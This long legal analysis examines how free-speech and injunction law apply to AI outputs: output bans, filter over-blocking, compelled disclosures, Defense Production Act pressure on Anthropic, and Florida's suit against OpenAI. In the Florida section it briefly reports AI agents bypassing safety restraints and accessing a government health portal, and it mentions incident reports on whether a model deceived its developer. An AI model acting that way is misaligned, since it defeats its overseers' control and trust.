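The modern incitement test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. Incitement requires advocacy of imminent lawbreaking, and an explanation of how to culture a pathogen doesn't advocate anything. Lawbreaking may not be imminent either, since the person asking may be a student or a novelist, and even a terrorist might need months to act.

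Speech counts as integral to crime only if it is, in Hudson's words, "directly linked to and designed to facilitate the commission of a crime". A company that builds a general-purpose model does not design its answers to help with a particular crime. This changes if the company markets the model to criminals or keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer plans a crime.

The closest precedent for a published manual is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer had followed a book called *Hit Man*, and a federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which no AI company would concede. Similarly, a federal law forbids teaching others how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent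 federal crime, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one.

Minnesota's highest court made a similar distinction in 2014, in the case of a nurse who told suicidal people online how to hang themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but kept its ban on assisting one, even when the assistance consists only of words, because assistance is directly connected to a particular death.

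Chat logs make it unusually hard to say whether an AI company knows what a user intends. Suppose a user writes that he wants to poison his neighbor's well and asks which chemical to buy. The company's computers have recorded his purpose, but perhaps no employee has read it. Courts have not settled whether the company then knows his purpose. An order to stop serving accounts that staff have already flagged for violent plans would be much easier to defend than a ban on discussing poisons.

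The government can still restrict protected instructions if it satisfies strict scrutiny. Its case would be strongest for detailed steps that substantially help someone make a biological weapon, since the government's interest is compelling and few people need those steps from a chatbot. Even then, it would have to explain why a less restrictive rule allowing access for verified researchers would not work. For intrusion code, the government could also argue, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating the code's function, but that argument would not cover an essay explaining the same software flaw.

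### Repeating a defamatory statement

A much narrower output ban forbids a company to repeat one false statement. American judges traditionally refused to issue injunctions against defamation, leaving victims to seek damages. Many courts now allow an injunction after a trial if it covers only statements that the court has found false and defamatory. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), for example, California's highest court allowed an order against a woman who kept making false claims about a neighboring restaurant, including that it served tainted food, but narrowed the order so that she could still complain to the authorities. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider such injunctions in *Tory v. Cochran* (2005), but the plaintiff died, and the justices set aside the order without deciding whether such injunctions are constitutional in general.

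A defamation claim against an AI company can be difficult to prove. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer did not believe it.

Even if a plaintiff won, an effective order would be hard to write, because a model can express the same accusation in countless ways, while a newspaper can just delete a sentence. An order covering only the exact words would be nearly useless, and an order against ever connecting the plaintiff's name with embezzlement would block accurate reports of the lawsuit. A judge could instead forbid the company to let its model state the accusation as fact, and require it to make reasonable efforts to prevent further repeats when someone reports one.

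Cruder fixes can block answers about the wrong people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false answer. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

### Filters block lawful outputs too

Companies comply with output bans mostly through filters, which check requests or answers automatically but block some lawful material and miss some unlawful material. Suppose, with invented figures, that Minnesotans send an image generator one million requests in a month, of which 1,000 would produce unlawful images. A filter that catches 99% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones would stop 990 unlawful images and 9,990 lawful ones. It would miss ten unlawful images, exposing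 the company to as much as $5 million in penalties under Minnesota's law. If the company tightened the filter so that it missed only one unlawful image but blocked 5% of lawful requests, it would stop 49,950 lawful images. When unlawful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more lawful material than unlawful.

A company that faces a $500,000 penalty for each prohibited output its filter misses, but no penalty for refusing a lawful request, will choose a stricter filter. The Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Such a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. Minnesota's law has the same flaw, because a company's good faith and careful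 precautions are no defense.

Over-blocking can invalidate a law even when its purpose is compelling. A Pennsylvania statute let the state order internet providers to block websites containing child sexual abuse material, but the providers' methods also blocked other sites that shared the same address. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge found that the providers had blocked more than a million lawful sites to reach about 400 targets, and he struck the statute down.

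The state has a reasonable reply in xAI's case, because xAI admits that it can switch off particular image-editing features. Blocking pictures of real people in underwear would still let users make coloring pages and restore family photographs, so the loss may be modest. A filter for dangerous chemistry could cause a much greater loss, since the same question may come from a poisoner or from a nurse treating a poisoned child. In either case, a judge deciding whether a ban is narrow enough would need evidence about how often the available filters fail and what they block by mistake. A ban that requires effective precautions would be easier to defend than one that requires perfection, because companies could answer a doubtful but probably lawful request without risking a penalty.

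## Can the government compel warnings, disclosures or refusals?

Under a conditional halt, officials let a developer release a model only if it does what they ask, such as adding a filter, a warning or a safety report. The First Amendment protects a decision to stay silent as well as a decision to speak, so the government must separately justify any condition that forces a company to say something. Judges readily let the government require plain facts about a product, but they are much more hostile to rules that make a company give an opinion, repeat the state's side of a debate or call its own product harmful on disputed evidence.

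### Facts, opinions and controversy

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the state disciplined him. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, and its reasoning became a lenient test for required commercial disclosures. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that this test applies.

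If a required disclosure is commercial speech but does not qualify for the *Zauderer* test, a court may apply the intermediate scrutiny test that the Supreme Court set out for advertising in *Central Hudson* (1980). If the disclosure is not commercial speech, courts usually start with strict scrutiny.

The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer*'s lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court found this requirement unduly burdensome even though the disclosure was factual.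 A two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages, and California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

Lower courts have since struggled to interpret the word "uncontroversial". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the city of Berkeley require shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But courts have rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

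Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 matter most for AI. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court said the state might be able to require a company to publish its existing terms of service. But it applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement and blocked it, because companies would have to describe their policies using the state's categories and so reveal their opinions on controversial political topics.

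The California law challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses, before offering a new service to the public, to assess whether it might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In effect, the law halted each new service until the business had done both. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because businesses had to "opine on" the danger of other people's speech and then address it.

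### Disclosing training data

California's AB 2013 is an early test of how these precedents apply to AI. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law also covers models released as far back as 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

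xAI sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the order. Bernal reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI argued that California really wanted to root out biased data and so influence what models say. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates outputs.

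He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, even though he was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once the parties produced evidence about how useful the summaries are, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI also claimed that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, but it described those secrets too generally to win at this stage.

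Bernal's choice of test is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, points out that the court held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* applies even when a law is not aimed at deception. The nonprofit compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI compared training data to ingredients in its own trade secret argument.

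xAI has a better argument about two of the 12 topics, which ask how the datasets further the model's "intended purpose" and why the developer cleaned them. The nonprofit sees no controversy in either. But a developer may clean data by removing racist or politically extreme text, and an explanation of that choice could look like the content-moderation opinions in *X Corp.* A court could protect xAI from having to explain such choices and still uphold the rest of the law.

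The law remains in force during xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In its May brief, xAI called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Not all free-speech advocates support the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announces a brief arguing that transparency laws can break AI companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

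The Supreme Court may change the rules first. Bernal relied on *Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information to a state agency. The drug industry has asked the Court to review that decision in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), the industry is asking whether a reporting duty should get only intermediate scrutiny, and survive it, whenever it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product. On June 22 the Court invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, writes that the Court eventually agrees to hear roughly 70–75% of the cases in which it invites those views.

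### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

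The incident reports are easier to defend because they mostly concern questions of fact, such as whether someone stole a model's weights and people were hurt as a result. They also go to an agency, as in *Stolfi*, which Bernal read as treating reports to the government more leniently than direct disclosures to the public. Some reports will require judgment, for example about whether a model deceived its developer, but a company can describe what happened without taking a political position.

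The published frameworks are more open to legal challenge. In them, a company must predict catastrophic dangers and say how it will handle them, which resembles the reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California can answer that those reports concerned harmful content, most of it written by other people, whereas SB 53 concerns deaths and enormous property damage caused by the company's own product. The developer also writes its own framework and may redact trade secrets. Several developers had already published such policies voluntarily, which makes it harder to call the duty a heavy burden. A company that had no view about catastrophic risk, or thought the whole idea mistaken, would have a stronger objection.

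A dispute over California's climate disclosure laws may show which disclosures the government can compel. SB 261 requires companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while an appeal proceeds, but did not block a companion law requiring emissions figures. At the hearing in January, the judges looked for a line between standardized data and narrative that depends on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). If the court draws that line, a law requiring test results and incident reports would be safer from challenge than one requiring an essay on how a model might cause a catastrophe.

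### Warnings to chatbot users

Several states have passed laws requiring companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, to disclose that they are AI. New York's law took effect in November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's followed in January 2026 and also requires reminders to take a break. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon's takes effect in January 2027 and will let users sue for $1,000 per violation.

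FIRE compares these laws to social media rules that judges have blocked. The closest case is *NetChoice v. Weiser*, about a Colorado law that required platforms to display warnings to minors. On November 6, 2025, Judge William Martínez held that the law probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it. He refused to apply *Zauderer* and found that the law failed strict scrutiny, according to Goldman's *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (2025). AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that Martínez did not consider the warnings commercial speech, since they proposed no transaction and platforms had no economic reason to give them. He also treated claims about social media's effects as opinions in an ongoing debate. Colorado dropped its appeal on December 2, 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v.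 Weiser* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued over a similar Minnesota law in April.

Martínez's first reason is too broad. Cigarette makers have no economic reason to print health warnings either, and as the nonprofit in xAI's case notes, courts routinely treat unwelcome product facts as commercial speech. His second reason is more persuasive, and it suggests the wording of a chatbot notice will matter a great deal. "You are talking to an AI" is true, brief and about the product, whereas "Chatbots damage young people's mental health" is a contested generalization. A reminder to take a break falls in between, because it gives advice but takes no side in a scientific dispute.

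How often a notice must appear also matters. A notice at the start of a conversation barely burdens the company, but one attached to every reply could ruin an interactive story, and after *NIFLA* a disclosure requirement can be too burdensome even if the statement is true.

### Colorado and discriminatory outputs

Colorado's SB24-205 went beyond disclosure. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a mortgage or a job, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

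xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Its lawyers argued that by separating disfavored discrimination from favored discrimination, the state forced xAI "to alter Grok" so that its answers fitted a "highly politicized viewpoint", according to the radio station WFMD. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. An official said in a Justice Department statement that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". But the department's legal claim was about equal protection. It argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability for unequal results.

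No judge has ruled on either theory. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that all sides had agreed to. Under its terms, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), Colorado may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules, and it had not filed by mid-November. The pause also covers the law's replacement, SB 26-189, which Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes as a narrower framework for automated decisions. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel.

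xAI's theory is strongest if Colorado tries to change what a chatbot says about race in conversation. The diversity exemption would then look like the favoritism that sank the state's counseling law in *Chiles*. For mortgages and hiring, the theory is weak. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", yet the ban still regulates conduct. A score that leads a bank to reject someone has even less to do with expressing an idea than the sign does. The equal protection claim does not depend on whether outputs are speech, so it could succeed even if xAI's First Amendment claim failed.

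### Is a required refusal speech?

Oregon's chatbot law also requires a companion chatbot to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral to crisis services. Lawyers could describe that duty in three ways, and each leads to a different legal test.

A developer could call such a requirement compelled speech, comparing itself to a newspaper editor whom the state forces to print a message. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. An order that a chatbot add the opposing view whenever it criticizes a politician would be very similar to that law. Requiring a chatbot to display a crisis line's telephone number is a much milder imposition, since the number is a fact that almost nobody disputes.

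Users could call a required refusal a restriction on speech, because they lose the rest of the conversation. This is the most accurate description. The words "I can't help with that" are technically a compelled sentence, but any lawsuit would be over the missing answer, so a judge should apply the same tests as for an output ban. Otherwise, a legislature could avoid those tests by ordering chatbots to refuse to discuss a subject instead of forbidding them to discuss it.

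The state could call the duty a rule about product design, like a requirement for smoke alarms. The duty applies whatever view of suicide the chatbot expresses, the company chooses the words, and the state can judge compliance by how often the detector works. This is a good argument for the detector but a less convincing one for the interruption, because the law applies only when people discuss a particular subject. Florida's request that a court limit ChatGPT's first-person language raises a similar problem, since it concerns both the product's presentation and its words.

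The best description therefore depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Best description | Likely First Amendment test |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot must disclose that it is AI | Compelled commercial speech | *Zauderer* |
| A chatbot must give the state's view on a disputed subject | Compelled speech | Strict scrutiny |
| A chatbot must refuse to discuss a lawful subject | Restriction on speech | Strict scrutiny |
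| A loan-scoring model must not reject applicants because of their race | Regulation of conduct | Rational-basis review |
| An AI agent must stop when its operator sends a shutdown command | Regulation of design | Rational-basis review |

### Forcing a company to remove safeguards

The government may also want a model to refuse less. In February 2026, before *Anthropic v. Department of War* reached court, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's two remaining usage limits. He never used the Act, so no court decided whether it would have allowed this.

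In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the government orders. The president's power under the Defense Production Act to put defense orders first clearly covers an existing product. The Act also lets him require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate their services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

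If Hegseth had demanded the same model without the contractual limits, the government could have argued that it wanted an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product, and the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favors the government here. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and a judge might expect clearer authority from Congress. The government would have pointed out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

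Forced retraining would also raise a compelled-speech claim, but the closest precedent was never resolved. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that code is speech, citing cases such as *Bernstein* and *Corley*, and that the government could not make it write code it considered dangerous. The government replied that it wanted the software for its function and that Apple remained free to criticize the order. The FBI then found another way into the phone and withdrew its request. Also in February 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to unlock a different iPhone, but only because no statute authorized such an order. That ruling would have helped Anthropic less, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel.

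Apple's speech argument was fairly weak because its software would have communicated with a phone rather than a person. Anthropic's would have been stronger because Claude writes to people, and identifiable people chose the rules about what it refuses. The government could again cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, which held that the government could make law schools host military recruiters whose policies they opposed, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Military users would hardly have thought that Anthropic endorsed autonomous weapons after it had publicly refused to support them. The government's argument would be stronger if it wanted Claude to translate documents than if it wanted Claude to defend a policy Anthropic opposes.

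Defying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior.

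## What must be shown to win an emergency order from a court?

To win an emergency order in federal court, a state that wants to halt an AI model and a company that wants to block the state's action must meet the same test. Each must show that it will probably win the case, that waiting for a final decision would likely do serious harm, and that the order would do more good than damage. A forecast about AI is seldom enough to meet this test, although a state attorney general may face an easier one in state court.

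### The federal test

In federal court, Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires a party that wants a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice to swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can respond. Its lawyer must also describe in writing any attempt to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. The judge can extend the TRO for another 14 days for good cause, but a longer extension needs the restrained party's consent.

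The judge also decides how much security the winning party must post. The federal government is exempt, but a state suing in federal court is not. If a judge halted a leading commercial model and set the security to match the developer's possible losses, few private plaintiffs could afford to post it.

The order must also describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without referring to another document, because a company that guesses wrong may be in contempt. An order against releasing "unsafe" models would be too vague, but one against releasing a named model until a named laboratory finishes a specified test would be clear enough to obey.

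The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because the noise could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that:

1. it is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
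3. the balance of hardships tips in its favor;
4. the order would serve the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm as enough because the groups had a strong legal claim. The Supreme Court called that too lenient. It added that the Navy would have won even if the groups had proved irreparable harm, because the need for realistic training outweighed that harm. Judges generally apply the same four factors to TROs.

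An official's warning that a new model could help someone attack a power grid shows that harm is possible, but *Winter* requires that it be likely. A 1% chance of catastrophe might count for a lot under the Hand formula that Chief Justice Burger used in *Nebraska Press*, but it is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The Supreme Court has not explained how *Winter* applies to a very small chance of catastrophe.

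### Extra rules when the order restricts speech

In August 1966 a white supremacist group held a rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the next evening. Local officials obtained a ten-day court order against further rallies without trying to notify the group. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not issue such an order without hearing from the other side unless the officials show that they could not notify it. Justice Abe Fortas reasoned that a judge who hears only one side may get the facts wrong and write an order that is too broad.

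Officials can reach a large AI developer by telephone within minutes, so *Carroll* would almost always rule out an *ex parte* order against it that restricted speech. They would have a better case against an anonymous programmer who is about to publish stolen weights, since they may not know whom to notify. It is less clear what a judge could do about a known programmer who would upload the weights as soon as notice arrived, because giving notice would be possible but would defeat the purpose of the order.

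*Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) limits how broad an order may be. A Florida judge had restricted anti-abortion protests around a clinic after protesters disobeyed an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction must "burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest". This test is stricter than the one for a content-neutral statute because an injunction is aimed at particular people rather than everyone, which creates a greater risk of censorship. The Court upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway, but struck down a rule that kept protesters from approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic without their consent. An injunction restricting AI models could therefore be too broad even if a statute imposing the same restriction would be valid.

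A third rule helps people who say the government is silencing them. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), employees of an Illinois sheriff's office challenged the practice of firing workers who did not support the sheriff's party. Three justices wrote that the loss of First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury", and a majority of the Court has since adopted the statement. A developer that meets the first *Winter* factor by showing that a halt probably violates the First Amendment has therefore usually met the second, irreparable harm, as well.

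A developer whose outputs are not speech can still argue that lost business is irreparable harm. Losing money normally doesn't qualify, because the losing side can repay it later. But governments are largely immune from claims for lost profits, and many federal courts treat a loss that can't be recovered as irreparable.

### When a federal agency is the plaintiff

Some courts used to require less proof from agencies than from other parties. In 2022 Starbucks fired several workers who were organizing a union at a store in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board asked a judge to order their return while it decided whether the firings were illegal. The lower courts asked little more than whether the Board had "reasonable cause" for its accusation. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that agencies must satisfy the same four factors as anyone else unless Congress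 has clearly provided otherwise. Judges must also weigh the evidence themselves instead of deferring to the agency's preliminary view.

If Congress gave an AI regulator a general power to seek injunctions, the regulator would therefore have to prove likely harm. Congress could write an easier test, as it did for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, a judge weighs the hardships and the FTC's chance of winning, and courts have generally not required the agency to prove irreparable harm. *Starbucks* also does not bind state courts applying state law, which may help explain why Florida fought to keep its case against OpenAI out of federal court.

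### Florida's case against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. His office's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, the law against conduct that unreasonably harms the community. Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot gave false answers, encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. He also alleged that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's Florida users were under 13. He cited Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news.

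OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised a federal question because Uthmeier had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. In a July 10 motion, the state answered that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and mentioned COPPA only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS). The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Aileen Cannon agreed that the federal court had no jurisdiction, and the case went back to Highlands County in September, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

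Uthmeier had reason to care where the case was heard. A year earlier he had asked for a temporary injunction against Snapchat under a Florida law that keeps children off certain social media. Federal judge Mark Walker refused to send that case back to state court and denied the injunction because he found the law probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Walker's view of the law is now in some doubt because a federal appeals court later suspended an injunction he had issued against it in a related case, according to NetChoice's case timeline.

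On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. Some news reports called it an emergency order, which Walker and Lotz corrected. He asked that OpenAI develop no new models without independent guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants minors kept off ChatGPT and an end to features that prolong conversations.

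Uthmeier's evidence includes the breach of Hugging Face, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian government health portal. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of these incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

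Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the injunction, because Altman had spoken publicly in favor of slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

### Florida's test, factor by factor

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a party must show that it has a substantial likelihood of success, that it lacks an adequate legal remedy such as damages, that irreparable harm is likely, and that the order would serve the public interest.

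Uthmeier's chance of success depends on which request the judge is considering. To prove deception, he must show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The company's admissions that its agents bypassed safety restraints are good evidence against a promise of safety, and the hearsay rule does not stop Florida from using OpenAI's own statements. The Axios report is weaker evidence. According to Piedmont Exedra, a federal judge rejected Elon Musk's 2025 request for an injunction against OpenAI partly because his evidence included hearsay and media reports, some of which were contradicted by sworn statements. Most of the incidents investigated so far are also not known to have caused real-world harm, as Walker and Lotz note.

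But while a misleading advertisement justifies an order against the advertisement, it does not obviously justify one against building a model that no Floridian has used. The nuisance claim fits that request better, but it faces an unfavorable precedent. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County wanted a judge to make gun companies redesign their products, and a Florida appeals court called this an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". Uthmeier can answer that a gun maker loses control of a gun after selling it, whereas OpenAI controls ChatGPT whenever someone uses it.

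| Florida's request | Connection to the June complaint | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy | Direct | The order must identify the forbidden claims |
| Stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent | Direct | Proof that OpenAI is collecting it |
| Keep minors off ChatGPT | Partial | Minors' right to receive lawful speech; milder options such as parental controls |
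| Stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations | Partial | The order would control how a chatbot expresses itself |
| Develop no new models without independent guardrails | Weak | Vague terms, effects outside Florida and reliance on forecasts |

Florida law favors the state on the next two factors. When a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, the general authority to protect health and safety, Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm and disregarded the availability of other remedies. If the judge applies that presumption, Uthmeier may not have to prove that irreparable harm is likely, as *Winter* would have required.

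Without the presumption, the facts are mixed. Uthmeier filed the motion 119 days after he sued, which suggests that the matter was not urgent. He can reply that OpenAI's removal of the case to federal court took up most of that time and that much of his evidence is newer than the lawsuit. OpenAI had also recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That makes immediate harm less likely, but the company could resume whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, and Florida does not trust it to make that judgment.

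As for the public interest, a ban on new models would leave the current ChatGPT running with its flaws and could delay a safer replacement. It would also affect people far beyond Florida. In June Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI cannot halt a model's training for Florida alone. If outputs or training count as speech, *Madsen* would require a narrower order, such as a ban on offering a new model to Floridians until outside testers have examined it. The judge would still have to define "new model" and "guardrails" and decide which testers count as independent.

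OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This fairly answers the claim that OpenAI endorsed the injunction, because a company can support a general slowdown without agreeing to stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI's public statements still make it harder for the company to claim that any pause would be disastrous. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no hearing or ruling on the motion.

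### Cutting off one user

In April 2026 a California judge issued a much narrower order. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked and threatened her. She said OpenAI's safety systems had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned it, but that the company upheld the ban and then restored his access a day later. Police later arrested him on four felony charges, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial. When the court ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state, Doe asked for a TRO.

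OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts. Judge Harold Kahn ordered that they stay suspended until a hearing on May 6, about three weeks later, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. In practice, the order prevented OpenAI from reversing its decision again before the hearing.

OpenAI objected on the user's behalf, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who wrote the article, was also troubled by the order. OpenAI may drop a customer whenever it likes, but a court order to do so restricts what that customer can read and write. The user was not a party to Doe's lawsuit and had no chance to speak for himself. Volokh asked whether a court could likewise cut off someone's Gmail, but acknowledged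 that some order of this kind might be justified for a dangerous and seriously ill person.

His procedural objection is convincing. In *Carroll*, nobody notified people who were easy to notify, and here the courts knew exactly who this man was. On the other factors, though, Doe's request was far stronger than Florida's. She identified one person, one likely victim and a history of threats, and the order affected no other customer.

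### xAI's attempt to stop Minnesota

A company can be denied an emergency order against the government because it waited too long to sue. xAI sued 81 days after Minnesota enacted its nudification ban in May 2026, and five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

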